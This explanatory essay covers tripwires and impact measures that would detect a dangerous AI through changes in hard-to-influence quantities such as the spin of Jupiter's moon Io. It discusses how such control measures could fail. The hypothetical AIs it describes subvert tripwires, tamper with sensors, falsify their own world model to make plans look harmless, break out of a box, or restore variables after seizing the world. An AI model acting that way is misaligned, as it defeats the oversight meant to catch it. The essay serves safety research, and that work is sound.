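# Changes in hard-to-influence quantities as evidence of dangerous optimization power

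## What the proposal is and the terms it uses

Io, one of Jupiter's four large moons, rotates about once every 42.5 hours. Suppose astronomers found it rotating measurably faster and could not attribute the change to tides, a collision or faulty instruments. People could not have caused it, because nobody has a machine that can push a moon hard enough to measurably change its rotation. One remaining explanation would be an artificial intelligence (AI) system with far more influence over the physical world than its makers intended.

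Hard-to-influence quantities are measurable features of the world that people can barely change with present means, because the features are remote, massive or cut off from human action. The proposal is to keep a list of these quantities and treat a change in any of them as a warning if no natural cause accounts for it. The people who keep the list would take such a change as evidence that something very powerful is at work.

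The word "barely" is needed because, strictly speaking, everybody moves everything. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, notes that a one-gram mass on Earth pulls the Moon towards it with an acceleration of roughly 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, so anyone who picks up a coin alters the Moon's path. But nobody can alter it by an amount that an instrument would detect.

### From a moon to a dangerous system

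Very few causes can change the rotation of a body as heavy as Io. Some are natural, such as tides, impacts and the movement of material inside the moon, and astronomers can estimate the effect of each. Once they have ruled these out, along with measurement error, an agent becomes a serious candidate. That agent must either control energy and machinery on a scale that no country has, or know a way of moving moons that human science lacks. Either would make the agent dangerous whatever its goal, because such resources or knowledge could serve almost any purpose, including ones that would kill people.

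*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives reasons to think that a powerful system may be dangerous even if its goal is harmless. It considers three modest goals: making paperclips, filtering the spam in one account and curing one person's cancer. A weak system will probably pursue these as its makers intended, but a very powerful one has more options, including some that satisfy the wording of the goal and defeat its purpose. For example, it could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy the cancer cells by killing the patient.

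The paperclip case also suggests why an AI system would disturb a moon. A system that makes paperclips without limit could take over the Earth's resources and then start using those of other planets. Mining a moon on that scale would change its spin as a by-product.

So calling a system "dangerous whatever its goal" means that everyone's future would depend on a goal that perhaps nobody had checked, not that every such system would do harm. Stuart Armstrong argues in his 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact* that once a superintelligent system is loose, its motivation is the most important fact about the future. The name of the next American president, for example, hardly matters if the system is going to tile the universe with smiley faces.

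The first step of the argument is weaker than the last, because astronomers can rule out only the natural causes they have thought of. If a moon keeps its usual spin, that is little evidence of safety, because a system might be able to change the spin but have no reason to.

If the moon Io sped up, that would reveal optimization power, the ability to bring about outcomes that would otherwise be very improbable. Armstrong's post gives the example of a game against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Before the game, Armstrong knows almost nothing about the moves to come but knows who will lose. A chess engine has this power only over a chessboard, while whatever sped up Io would have it over something people had assumed no one could influence.

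### Tripwires

In AI safety, a tripwire is a condition set in advance that triggers an alarm, a shutdown or an inquiry if it is met. Setting it in advance matters because someone with a reason to carry on can explain away almost any single odd event afterwards.

The idea has roots in "Thinking inside the box", a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom about controlling an Oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Superintelligence 13*, part of a 2014 online reading group, one commenter remarked that few people had discussed automated self-destruction as a safeguard and pointed to the Oracle paper for some versions of it. The paper also contained what Armstrong's post calls a "proxy measure of human survival", which Armstrong compared to the much longer list of measurements in the post. The paper therefore included some form of both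 parts of the later proposal, a measurable proxy for something that matters and a mechanism that triggers without waiting for people to decide.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists tripwires among the standard ways of limiting what an AI can do, along with sealing it in a "box", shaping its incentives and stunting its abilities. John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes three types. Behavioural tripwires are detectors around a boxed system that pick up attempts to break out, for instance by radio. Ability tripwires are regular tests that lead to a shutdown if a skill improves too fast or comes near some threshold. Content tripwires monitor the system's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as a change in how it represents its final goals. The tests may run without the system's knowledge, and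 its makers can add "honey pots", which are temptations meant to expose a misbehaving system, such as a fake internet port wired to an off switch.

Monitoring a moon does not fit neatly into this scheme, because Bostrom's detectors all sit in or around a machine that its makers are already observing. Io is hundreds of millions of kilometres from any such machine, and a change in its rotation could reveal a system that had left its box months earlier, or one that nobody knew existed. The closest match is the ability tripwire, except that the evidence comes from something the system has done rather than from a test.

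Danaher reports that Bostrom had two worries about tripwires. An advanced system might subvert them in ways nobody foresaw, and developers might lose patience with alarms that kept interrupting their work. The second worry is about how people respond to an alarm, which would be harder if the alarm were a change in the spin of the moon Io. When a detector in a laboratory goes off, everyone knows which machine to switch off, but a change in Io's spin would not identify the system, the company or even the country responsible. The response would have to be an inquiry, or a halt broad enough to cover every suspect, and somebody would need the authority to order it.

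Carnegie Endowment (2024) later used "tripwire" in a related sense, for a level of AI capability tied to an "if-then commitment", a promise to take stated precautions if a model reaches that level. It suggests pairing these tripwires with very hard tests, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such tests can show what a model could do before it does it, whereas changes in remote physical quantities can show only what some system has already done.

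### An alarm outside the system or a penalty inside it

The same list of quantities can be used as an alarm, where people measure the quantities from outside the system and respond when one moves. It can also be used as a penalty, where designers write the list into the system's own goal so that a plan scores worse the more it would shift the quantities. Most of the published work is about penalties.

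That work depends on two further terms. An impact measure is a number meant to say how much a system's actions change the world. A baseline is the world used for comparison, since "change" means nothing without a "compared with what". Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, say that a system judging its own impact needs both of these and also a model that predicts what its actions will do. For Armstrong and Levinstein the baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. They write the system's overall goal as

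U = u − μR

where u is the reward for the assigned job, R is the impact measure and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put a ceiling on u and none on R, so that success at the job can never pay for unlimited disruption. In Armstrong's earlier version the job is to make paperclips, and the reward stops rising at a thousand of them. A system that has made its thousand gains nothing by taking over a steelworks, and would lose a good deal through the penalty.

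The system calculates R from its own forecasts before it acts. As Armstrong and Levinstein point out, this means nobody has to measure anything precisely, which is why they can discuss using millions or even billions of variables. An alarm, by contrast, needs an instrument for every quantity on its list, a forecast of the instrument's reading, and a person to compare the two. But an alarm covers more systems. A penalty restrains only an AI whose designers built it in, whereas Io would respond to any sufficiently powerful system, including one built by people who had never heard of impact penalties.

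The penalty and the outside alarm also fail in different ways. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an AI with such a penalty would end up using nanotechnology on a vast scale to force the world back onto the course it would have taken without the AI. The penalty would thus give the AI a motive to exercise enormous power. An outside alarm creates a similar motive only if the system knows about the alarm and has reason to avoid discovery. Too much sensitivity is harmful in both cases. Yudkowsky's *Safe impact measure* warns of a measure that rates every possible strategy as high-impact. A penalty based on such a measure would no longer steer the system towards anything safer, and people would learn to ignore an alarm based on it.

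Some proposals fall in between. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a fallback use in which the impact measure ranks the large effects of a plan by size and alerts the operators, who then decide. This alarm depends on the system's own forecast of its plan, so it is only as trustworthy as that forecast. Barnett's *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* lists four other roles, none of them as a set of outside instruments. A measure could restrain a system still unsure of its goal, serve as a precaution during testing, or limit the influence of narrow, single-task systems. Research on it might also make the concepts clearer.

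*Impact measure testing with honey pots and myopia*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a thought experiment that uses the moon to test a penalty. The experimenters would build an agent that maximizes only the reward it gets over a short, fixed number of steps, then offer it a huge reward for blowing up the moon. If the penalty works, the agent turns the reward down. The thought experiment concerns only one agent under test, but it treats the state of the moon as a visible sign of whether a system has stayed within bounds.

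### Power and harm

A slight increase in the speed of Jupiter's moon Io would be evidence about whether a system has great power, but not about whether it has done harm. The change would hurt nobody, while an ordinary program can kill a patient by miscalculating a dose. Someone who wanted to detect harm would count deaths, blackouts or thefts, and would spend most of their time sorting out causes unrelated to unusual power.

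Naiff and Goel discuss a much smaller-scale task, proposed by Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level, and do nothing else. They say a system that managed this would be powerful, because the feat is far beyond present technology. Yet it would have left the world almost exactly as it was. The reasoning from feat to power is the same as in the moon example, since a system that does something nobody can do must have abilities nobody has.

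Barnett makes a related distinction between an older meaning of "impact", the distance between two descriptions of the world, and a newer one, a difference in what somebody can achieve. A tripwire on Io detects impact in the older sense, and the detected change is then taken as evidence about ability, which is the newer sense. This evidence doesn't show whether anyone authorised the use of that ability, so a space agency that wanted an AI to work on Io would first have to take Io off the list.

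### How far the idea has got

The alarm is a theoretical proposal. Nobody appears to operate one, and no published paper seems to fully specify its quantities, thresholds and responses. The closest published version is a scheme, described in Armstrong's 2012 post and in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, that counts two worlds as the same when they agree on a very long list of variables. The 2015 list includes the rotational speed of Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

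Unlike a tripwire on hard-to-influence quantities, that scheme is a penalty, and it gives Io no extra weight for being hard to move. It is supposed to work by listing so many unrelated variables that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The tripwire would instead rely on a few quantities, chosen because so little can disturb them. Armstrong and Levinstein warn in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to any values it liked, so the list is useful only if it catches the AI before the sweeping changes begin. The same limit applies to the tripwire.

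## Choosing the variables and the comparison world

A world with a working AI always differs from a world without one, if only because it contains the AI. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong points out that any fully described world therefore has a probability close to zero either if the AI runs or if it doesn't. The possible worlds with the AI hardly overlap with those without it, so the difference between the two sets is as large as it can be, whatever the AI does. A penalty based on that difference would be the same for a takeover as for making a thousand paperclips.

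Armstrong gets around this by coarse-graining, which means comparing worlds only on a chosen list of variables. If the list is national incomes, weather and share prices, two worlds that match on all three count as the same world, even if only one of them has a computer running in a basement. Designers have to choose both the list and the world to compare with.

### The list

Armstrong's 2012 list is a deliberate jumble that includes the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage each city pumps, the pesticide farmers use on strawberries, ticket prices for travelling circuses and the number of lolcats (captioned cat pictures) people view each minute. Besides the spin of Io and the Shanghai closing prices, Armstrong and Levinstein list the air pressure in Dhaka and the average night-time brightness at the South Pole.

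The list of variables has to be broad because designers can't predict how an AI would misbehave. A system that built nanomachines might change the amount of iron in the upper atmosphere without affecting share prices, while one that gained power through trading would affect share prices but not the iron. In the discussion under his post, Armstrong argues that a long enough list could detect either kind of misbehavior, even if nobody had thought of it beforehand.

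The variables should be unrelated as well as numerous. Stock indices tend to rise and fall together, so a system that had learnt to steer one could probably steer the others, and the thousandth index would add little protection. Sewage, circus tickets and polar light, by contrast, have almost nothing to do with one another. To gain great power without disturbing a list of such variables, a system would have to hold all of them in place at once. Armstrong and Levinstein expect this to get harder quickly as variables are added. The number of distinguishable worlds certainly grows quickly, since 300 yes-or-no variables make about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

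One commenter answered by citing the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's remark that a designer can make a system so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. By this reasoning, not knowing where to look for a loophole in a list of a billion items is no reason to trust the list. Armstrong granted part of this, but replied that the AI in his scheme would have little to gain from a loophole because it can earn nearly all its reward by making its thousand paperclips, so even a small expected penalty should deter it. That reply helps only when the list is used to penalize the AI. An outside alarm also has to work on systems whose makers gave them no such modest goal.

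Designers can't choose the variables on physical grounds alone. Naiff and Goel conclude that the list has to reflect what people care about, and they retell a problem that Armstrong raised against tracking large objects, such as mountains and planets, and counting how much mass moves. An AI works out that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, and that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years as a result. Measured by mass moved, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. This matters less for a tripwire, because its variables serve as evidence and don't have to be things people care about.

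Some variables must be left off the list, such as the AI's own electricity use, which is one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples. It differs between the world with the AI and the world without it however well the AI behaves, so it would add the same penalty to every plan. The whole county's electricity use could stay on the list, provided the AI's share is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

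The variables don't need perfect definitions, because the comparison only requires that they sort worlds into groups in the same way with and without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein would be content to define the Shanghai closing numbers as whatever signal comes down one particular wire. That definition still works in a world with no stock exchange, where the wire might carry silence or noise.

A commenter under the 2012 post objected that anyone who can make an AI care about the iron in the atmosphere, rather than a sensor's reading or the AI's own estimate, has already done much of the work of making it care about human preferences. Armstrong replied that "iron" is far easier to define than "love", and that he could probably do it himself in a few weeks. He seems right about definitions, but the sensor could still be tampered with. An alarm has to rely on real instruments, so a system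 that controlled the wire from Shanghai would also control what the watchers saw.

### The world without the AI

Using a world where the AI never started as the baseline is technically difficult because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. If the AI is certain to start, it cannot calculate how likely anything would be if it had not started.

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore make the AI's start depend on chance. The signal that switches the AI on travels along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks it. X can be almost certain, since a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is. In the 2012 version, the chance event comes one step later. A "master" AI writes the source code for a "disciple"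 AI and sends it down the wire, where a random event occasionally erases it.

A similar idea appears in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities. Its users could ask how likely an event is, assuming that someone deletes the system's answer immediately, so that the answer can't influence the world. But if this assumption contradicts the system's training data, any probability could count as a valid answer. The noisy wire avoids this problem because a blocked signal is unlikely but possible.

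A blocked signal doesn't guarantee a world without AI, though. Armstrong and Levinstein admit in a footnote that the makers would probably try again. The AI would then compare a world where it starts today with one where it starts tomorrow, and those could be equally bad. In the Arbital article on low impact, Yudkowsky describes a related problem and credits Armstrong with noticing it. Two AIs share a task, and each would do all of it if the other failed. Each reasons that the same things would happen without it, so each rates its own impact as almost nil, even though together they may change a great deal.

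People would react to a running AI even if it did nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing it in a box so that people can't see whether it is on. Any visible difference between the two worlds would then come from the AI's decisions.

Research on side effects often measures change from a world in which the agent does nothing, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, but Naiff and Goel find faults in every version of this baseline. If the baseline is the world as it stood when the AI started, the AI has a reason to undo changes that others have made since. If it is the world in which the AI never acted, the AI has a reason to reverse its own past effects, including ones that people have come to rely on. If it is the world in which the AI stops acting now, a self-driving car entering a bend has to compare its steering with a crash. *Autonomous Alignment with Human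 Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) nonetheless adopts a step-by-step form of this last baseline, because it never penalizes the agent for doing nothing or penalizes it twice for the same effect.

Outside observers have a different problem. They can never observe the world in which the signal failed, so they have only past records and a forecast. A forecast of the Shanghai exchange is nearly useless. The choice of baseline hardly matters for Io, because so little besides the AI could change its spin. Its spin last year, its spin if the AI had never run, and its spin if the AI stopped today are practically the same.

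### The measure R and a test with coins

For any possible world w, the world vector V_w is the list of values that all the chosen variables take in w. Continuous quantities such as air pressure go into bins, so that tiny differences don't count. Worlds with the same vector form a cell. P(V_w|X) is the probability of that cell if the AI starts, P(V_w|¬X) is its probability if the AI doesn't, and Armstrong and Levinstein propose as one possible measure

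R = max over w of |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

The AI calculates how much its being switched on changes the probability of each cell. R is the largest of these changes, so it is zero if switching on the AI changes none of the probabilities.

A toy case that isn't in the paper shows a serious weakness in the formula. Let the variables be n independent fair coin flips. Without the AI, each of the 2ⁿ sequences has probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the AI makes the first coin always land heads, every sequence that begins with heads becomes twice as likely, and every sequence that begins with tails becomes impossible. Each sequence's probability has therefore changed by exactly 2⁻ⁿ, so R = 2⁻ⁿ. With a hundred coins, R is less than 10⁻³⁰, even though the AI completely controls one of them.

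Total variation distance, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, gives a very different result. It is half the sum of the absolute changes over all the cells, which here is ½ × 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = ½, however many coins there are. Equivalently, the AI has shifted the probability of the first coin landing heads by one half, and has shifted no event's probability by more.

If the AI fixes k of the n coins, R is (2ᵏ − 1)/2ⁿ and the total variation distance is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The table applies these formulas to a hundred coins and adds a case where the list also includes Io's spin, which astronomers can predict almost with certainty.

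| What the AI does (illustration) | R | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Fixes 1 coin | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.5 |
| Fixes 10 coins | 8 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.999 |
| Fixes 50 coins | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | almost 1 |
| Fixes 99 coins | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| Fixes all 100 coins | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Leaves the coins alone and changes Io's spin | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | almost 1 |

The last row matters most for a tripwire. If Io were the only variable, a change in its spin that was certain to happen would give an R close to 1. With a hundred unpredictable variables on the list as well, R drops to almost nothing. The coins spread the probability so thinly over the cells that no single cell can gain or lose much, even when Io's spin changes in a way that should be impossible. Lengthening the list, which Armstrong and Levinstein recommend for safety, makes this problem worse.

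R detects a future that the AI has fixed in nearly every respect, and an AI that remade the world might produce one. But an AI could control half of the coins with almost no effect on R. Designers could try to compensate with a huge μ, the weight on the penalty, but with a million coins the AI would then have to estimate probabilities to hundreds of thousands of decimal places.

Armstrong instead wanted one deviating variable to count as much as if all of them had deviated. In the comments, he makes fun of a guard who reports that every camera is clear except number five, which happens to be broken. The formula in his 2012 post comes closer to what he wanted. It integrates the difference in probability over all the cells, which gives twice the total variation distance, so a single fixed coin shows up clearly. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of their maximum might work, and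 total variation distance is an obvious candidate.

This distance has its own weakness, because it quickly gets close to its maximum of 1. Fixing ten of a hundred coins gives a distance of 0.999. Fixing the other ninety adds almost nothing, so an AI that had already fixed ten would lose little by fixing the rest. Many tiny changes can also bring the distance close to 1. If an AI shifted each of a billion coins from a 50% to a 50.01% chance of heads, the distance would be about 0.998, though nobody could detect the change by looking at any one coin.

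A simpler approach is to compare the variables one at a time and take the largest change. Io then scores almost 1 whatever else is on the list. The approach misses changes in how variables depend on each other. If an AI forced the second coin always to match the first, each coin would still be fair, so every separate comparison would give zero, while the total variation distance would be ½. That seems acceptable for a tripwire on a few hard-to-influence quantities, because the tripwire is meant to detect a change in any one of them.

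It also matters when the variables are compared, because an AI could seize the world, use it and then restore every variable before anyone checked. Armstrong proposes measuring the largest deviation at any moment, so that restoring the variables afterwards would not reduce the result. One commenter pointed out that the largest deviation over all time would be enormous in every case. Even if all goes well, people will have used the AI for something, so the world in a hundred million years will look very different. The commenter suggested giving later moments exponentially less weight.

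### Butterflies

In the examples so far, the coins moved only if the AI moved them. But much of the real world is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow into large ones. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which disturbs the air and eventually changes the weather. Somewhere the weather delays a conception by a few seconds, and a different child is born who grows up to change history. Switching on a computer would have the same kind of effect, so every plan open to an AI, including doing nothing, eventually leads to a different world.

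An impact measure that counts all of this is useless, because it gives every action the maximum score. It may also be dangerous, because it could work during training and fail later. Yudkowsky warns in the Arbital article that an AI in training might have a crude picture of the world in which most actions affect only a few things, so the penalty would work and the AI would behave well. Once the AI learned better physics, it would realise that everything it does affects everything, and the penalty would no longer favour one plan over another. By then the AI might be too clever for anyone to shut down.

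Armstrong's answer is for the AI to first estimate the probability of each cell with itself switched on and with itself switched off, and only then subtract, rather than estimate how different the two actual worlds would be. An AI may be quite sure that its existence will move a hurricane from one place to another, but if it has no idea which places, it will give a hurricane in Florida the same probability in both forecasts, so the difference is zero.

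The coins show how much the order matters. Naiff and Goel express the idea of a long list as the expected largest gap between any variable's values in the actual and baseline worlds. Suppose that just running the AI stirs the air enough to re-randomize all hundred coin tosses without changing the odds. At least one coin will almost certainly differ between the two worlds, so this expected gap is practically at its maximum, but R and the total variation distance are both exactly zero.

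Weather seems to behave like the coins in this respect. In a 1972 talk reprinted as *The Butterfly Effect* (2020), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked whether a butterfly could set off a tornado, and observed that if it could, it could just as well prevent one. He proposed that over the years such tiny disturbances don't change the number of tornadoes, and at most change their order.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

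Yudkowsky didn't think this solved the problem. He objected that the AI would use nanotechnology to cancel out its own butterfly effects. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the AI can always do nothing, so the penalty for using nanotechnology only has to outweigh the value of the job. He sketched an easy case in which the penalty covers only the world outside a sealed box during the next hour. Yudkowsky answered that physics isn't stable enough for that, because even a difference in which transistors fire would, like any other small disturbance, have effects that spread beyond a sterilized box.

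Christiano's central point was that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. Shuffling electrons one way or another may well change where a hurricane strikes, but the AI assigns about the same probability to any particular hurricane after either shuffle. Yudkowsky responded with a story in which someone asks an AI whether a certain program ever halts. The AI answers yes, and seeing the answer makes the person sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, in the most hurricane-like way it can.

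The story requires the AI to know what the sneeze did, and Christiano argued that it couldn't. He compared a hurricane to the exclusive-or (XOR) of a million events, meaning that it happens if an odd number of them happen. Changing any one event changes the result. But if even one of the others is a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is 50% with or without the change.

Wedrifid, another commenter, objected that the 50% exists only in someone's ignorance. In the actual universe, one sequence of events leads to a hurricane and the other doesn't. Wedrifid added that an observer needs only a little information about each of the other events to learn something from one of them. Christiano agreed, but said that the amount learned shrinks exponentially with the number of uncertain events. A calculation supports Christiano's point. If an AI can predict each of just a thousand independent events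 with 99% accuracy, its forecast of the result differs from 50% by less than one part in a billion.

Wedrifid was still right that comparing beliefs doesn't measure what an action actually did. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, makes the general point that two causal models can give the same probabilities for the outcomes of every action, and therefore the same average effects, but different answers about what an action changed in a particular case. For example, a fair coin has the same odds whether the AI leaves it alone or turns it over after it lands, even though turning it over changes the result. Ignoring that change looks like a strength in a penalty, because an AI can choose its actions only by what it can foresee.

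Some side effects are foreseeable, however, and on these Yudkowsky's side had the stronger argument. Wedrifid described another case in which the answer to the question about the program also proves a theorem. The AI foresees that the theorem will lead to new physics, and the physics to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer would reveal just as much. Every option therefore has large, predictable consequences, and an AI that has to minimize them may do something drastic. Yudkowsky congratulated Wedrifid and said his own example would have been an answer that predictably makes a researcher break up with a partner, after which the AI goes to extreme lengths to reunite them.

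Christiano's reply made a narrower claim than his first comment had suggested. In his design, the AI writes its answer in a protected register, the operators destroy everything else in the box after half an hour, and nobody reads the answer until the hour is up. The penalty ignores the answer's later effects, so the AI has no reason to prevent them. Yudkowsky asked whether this was more than an AI that cares only about the next hour, has a limited output and gets blown up afterwards, since none of the safety seemed to come from an impact measure. Christiano largely agreed. He had only wanted to show that the shuffling of electrons was not an objection, and he doubted that Armstrong's more general scheme was possible.

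Comparing beliefs therefore removes only the butterfly effects that the AI cannot predict. Armstrong accepted that the AI could predict some variables. For example, it might foresee the Dow Jones average if a company that makes safe AI were about to go public on the strength of its first test. He wrote that the AI would then expect a large penalty for any output, so it would produce none. That is safe but useless, so he wanted variables that small disturbances make unpredictable but that still respond predictably to large ones. The volatility of the Dow Jones might work better than its level.

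A tripwire needs nearly the opposite kind of quantity, one that stays steady enough for people reading instruments to notice a disturbance. Chaos is useful in a penalty because it hides the AI's small effects from the AI itself, but it would also hide large effects from those people.

How much an AI can foresee can also change. Forecasters have long thought that detailed weather prediction is limited to about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports useful predictions at least 33 days ahead, made by using machine learning to adjust the starting conditions. These were hindcasts, forecasts of weather that had already happened, so they show that good enough starting conditions exist, but not that anyone could find them in time. A system that could find them in time would have to count some weather as its own impact that a weaker system could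 attribute to chance.

Basing a penalty on beliefs also gives the AI an incentive to hold false ones. Naiff and Goel point out that an AI could alter its own model of the world until its plans appeared harmless. They think this incentive is stronger than the familiar one to tamper with a reward signal, because a false model would help the AI achieve things in the real world. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky asks whether it would be all right to release poison as long as one didn't know whom it would hurt. Coarse variables handle this case fairly well, because the death rate can be one of them, and the AI can predict that it will rise even without knowing who will die.

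### A data centre and a close election

An AI asked to cool a data centre could do nothing, cool the building in the ordinary way, or bring on a new ice age, which would cool it more efficiently. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, both ways of cooling would eventually change the position of almost every molecule of air on Earth, compared with doing nothing. A measure that counts displaced molecules therefore can't distinguish between them, and might rule out both or allow both. Average regional temperatures can, because an ice age would change the forecast for each region and ordinary cooling wouldn't.

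A harder case keeps the averages constant. Suppose the hurricanes that ordinary cooling shifts happen to strike empty land. The AI could instead steer hurricanes into the industrial countries, which would then emit less of the gas that warms the planet and makes the building hard to cool. The total number of hurricanes would stay the same, so the change would not show up in a list that contains only the worldwide total. It would show up in a list of hurricanes by country, because the forecast for each target would jump from a small probability to near certainty. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky describes how a badly built AI might reason that since every butterfly moves all the air anyway, the air may as well end up somewhere useful.

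Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an election that one wavering voter will decide. An AI makes the voter's breakfast and serves apricots instead of biscuits. Partly because of this, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, because many other trivial things could have changed the result of such a close vote. If the AI couldn't predict the effect of the apricots, R is also low, since Alice's chances were the same in both forecasts. But if the AI knew the voter well enough to predict the result, R is high, because Alice's win was a foreseeable consequence of serving apricots.

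The formula's second verdict seems better than the general rule. An AI that makes one breakfast is unremarkable, but one that could decide every close election through small influences would have a great deal of power over a country. Observers would have trouble detecting this because each result would look like one that could have happened anyway. Election results would therefore make a poor tripwire, even though they matter to people.

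## What makes a quantity hard to influence

Almost anything can tip a close election, while the spin of Jupiter's moon Io is extremely hard to change. Distance, mass and insulation from human action make such a quantity hard to influence. These obstacles often occur together, but technology makes some of them easier to overcome much faster than others.

### Distance, mass and insulation

Distance delays influence and weakens it. Light takes about 33 to 54 minutes to get from Earth to Jupiter, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, and nothing travels faster. Machinery is far slower. NASA's Juno probe took almost five years to make the trip. Signals also spread out as they travel, so at twice the distance from a transmitter, each square metre receives a quarter of the power.

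Distance alone does little to make a quantity hard to influence. The Voyager 1 probe, which NASA launched in 1977, is now about a light-day from Earth, and engineers can still rewrite parts of its memory by radio. A faint signal is enough because the probe has an antenna to receive commands and a computer to carry them out. Io has no such equipment, so anyone who wanted to change its spin would have to supply the force themselves.

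A heavier body needs a larger push, because the same change in motion takes more energy and more momentum, and something else has to supply that momentum. Speeding up Io's spin requires either rearranging the moon's interior or giving an opposite twist to another object, such as rocket exhaust or Jupiter.

Causal insulation means that there is no known way to affect the variable. Nobody has found a way to change the half-life of uranium-238, for example, but a discovery could suddenly end that protection. Nobody can change how brightly a star shone a thousand years ago either, because influence would have to travel back in time.

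### Disturbing and steering

Disturbing a quantity means making it differ from what it would otherwise have been, while steering it means bringing it to a value chosen in advance. Weather is easy to disturb but hard to steer. If the butterfly argument is right, lifting a finger changes next year's storms, but nobody can make a particular storm happen. Steering a quantity away from its natural course also disturbs it, so a quantity that is hard to disturb is at least as hard to steer.

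What to look for depends on the quantity. An unexpected hurricane is no evidence of a powerful system, so observers would need signs of steering, such as storms that repeatedly spared one country. Any measurable disturbance of Jupiter's moon Io would be remarkable. Physicists can also calculate how a moon responds to a push, so a system strong enough to disturb Io could probably steer it too.

### Influence that passes through many steps

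Distance in kilometres is a poor guide to difficulty, as Voyager shows. In *Optimization at a Distance*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) instead treats two parts of the world as far apart if many intermediate steps lie between them. Someone planning a party is far from it in this sense, even if it will be held in the same room, because everything that happens in the meantime lies between the plan and the party.

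Wentworth relies on an earlier result called the Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. If each player garbles the message slightly, almost nothing is left at the end of a long line except what nearly every player passes on nearly perfectly, such as the rough length of the message. In a box of gas, collisions soon scramble any pattern in the positions of the molecules, while their number and their total energy stay the same.

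By this reasoning, a push should leave a longer-lasting trace in Io's spin than in the air. The swirl from a handclap disappears within seconds, but a spinning body in empty space keeps its angular momentum until something takes it away.

Noise doesn't always destroy influence, because many imperfect copies can together preserve information that each one loses. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error at every cut. The error in any single string keeps growing, but the typical error of each generation's average length stays below that of a single cut, however many generations there are. Wentworth compares optimization at a distance to a phased array, a set of small antennas whose waves add up to one strong beam. An AI system could likewise influence distant things by coordinating many small actions.

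A standard theorem about information sets a limit on this. It measures optimization in bits by comparing how probable each outcome is with the optimizer and without it. If a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots, and someone tilts the box so that it must land in one of four, again with equal chances, the tilt has applied two bits of optimization, because it has halved the number of possibilities twice. Let M₀ be the optimizer's own output and M₁, M₂ and so on the later stages of the world, each depending only on the one before. If D(Mᵢ) is the number of bits applied to stage i, then

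D(Mᵢ₊₁) ≤ D(Mᵢ)

The proof uses the number of bits applied to two neighbouring stages as a pair. The optimizer changes stage i but not the rule that leads from it to stage i + 1, so this number equals D(Mᵢ). It also equals D(Mᵢ₊₁) plus a non-negative term, so D(Mᵢ₊₁) can't exceed D(Mᵢ).

The theorem shows that the number of bits can never grow along the chain, but not that it must shrink, or how fast. The limit it sets also depends heavily on what the optimizer's output is compared with. A computer game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second takes 36 million of them in an hour, so anything a player can reliably bring about in that time must have had a chance of at least 1 in 2^(36 million) under random button-pressing. But if the comparison is with a player who leaves the keyboard alone, a single keypress counts as infinitely many bits, and the limit rules nothing out.

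The theorem also doesn't explain why Io is hard to move, because it limits how precisely an optimizer can choose among outcomes but doesn't account for the energy needed to produce them. Suppose that without an AI the chance of Io's spin changing by 1% this century is 10⁻³⁰. Making the change certain takes about 100 bits, and a message of 13 ordinary characters can carry 104. So the theorem doesn't rule out doing this with one short instruction to a sufficiently capable recipient.

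Armstrong and Levinstein base one of their possible impact measures on how influence gets lost. They suggest that an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London had a very low impact if nobody today could tell whether the person ever existed. For an AI, they would measure the share of all data about the world, perhaps fifty years later, that an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had ever run. As written, their formula gives a larger result for an AI that is harder to detect, so designers would have to invert it before using it as a penalty.

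In the comments on Wentworth's post, David Johnston prefers to look for systems that affect big parts of their environment, whether near or far. A moon is hard to influence more because of its size than its distance, and energy is the natural way to measure that difficulty.

### The energy needed to speed up Io

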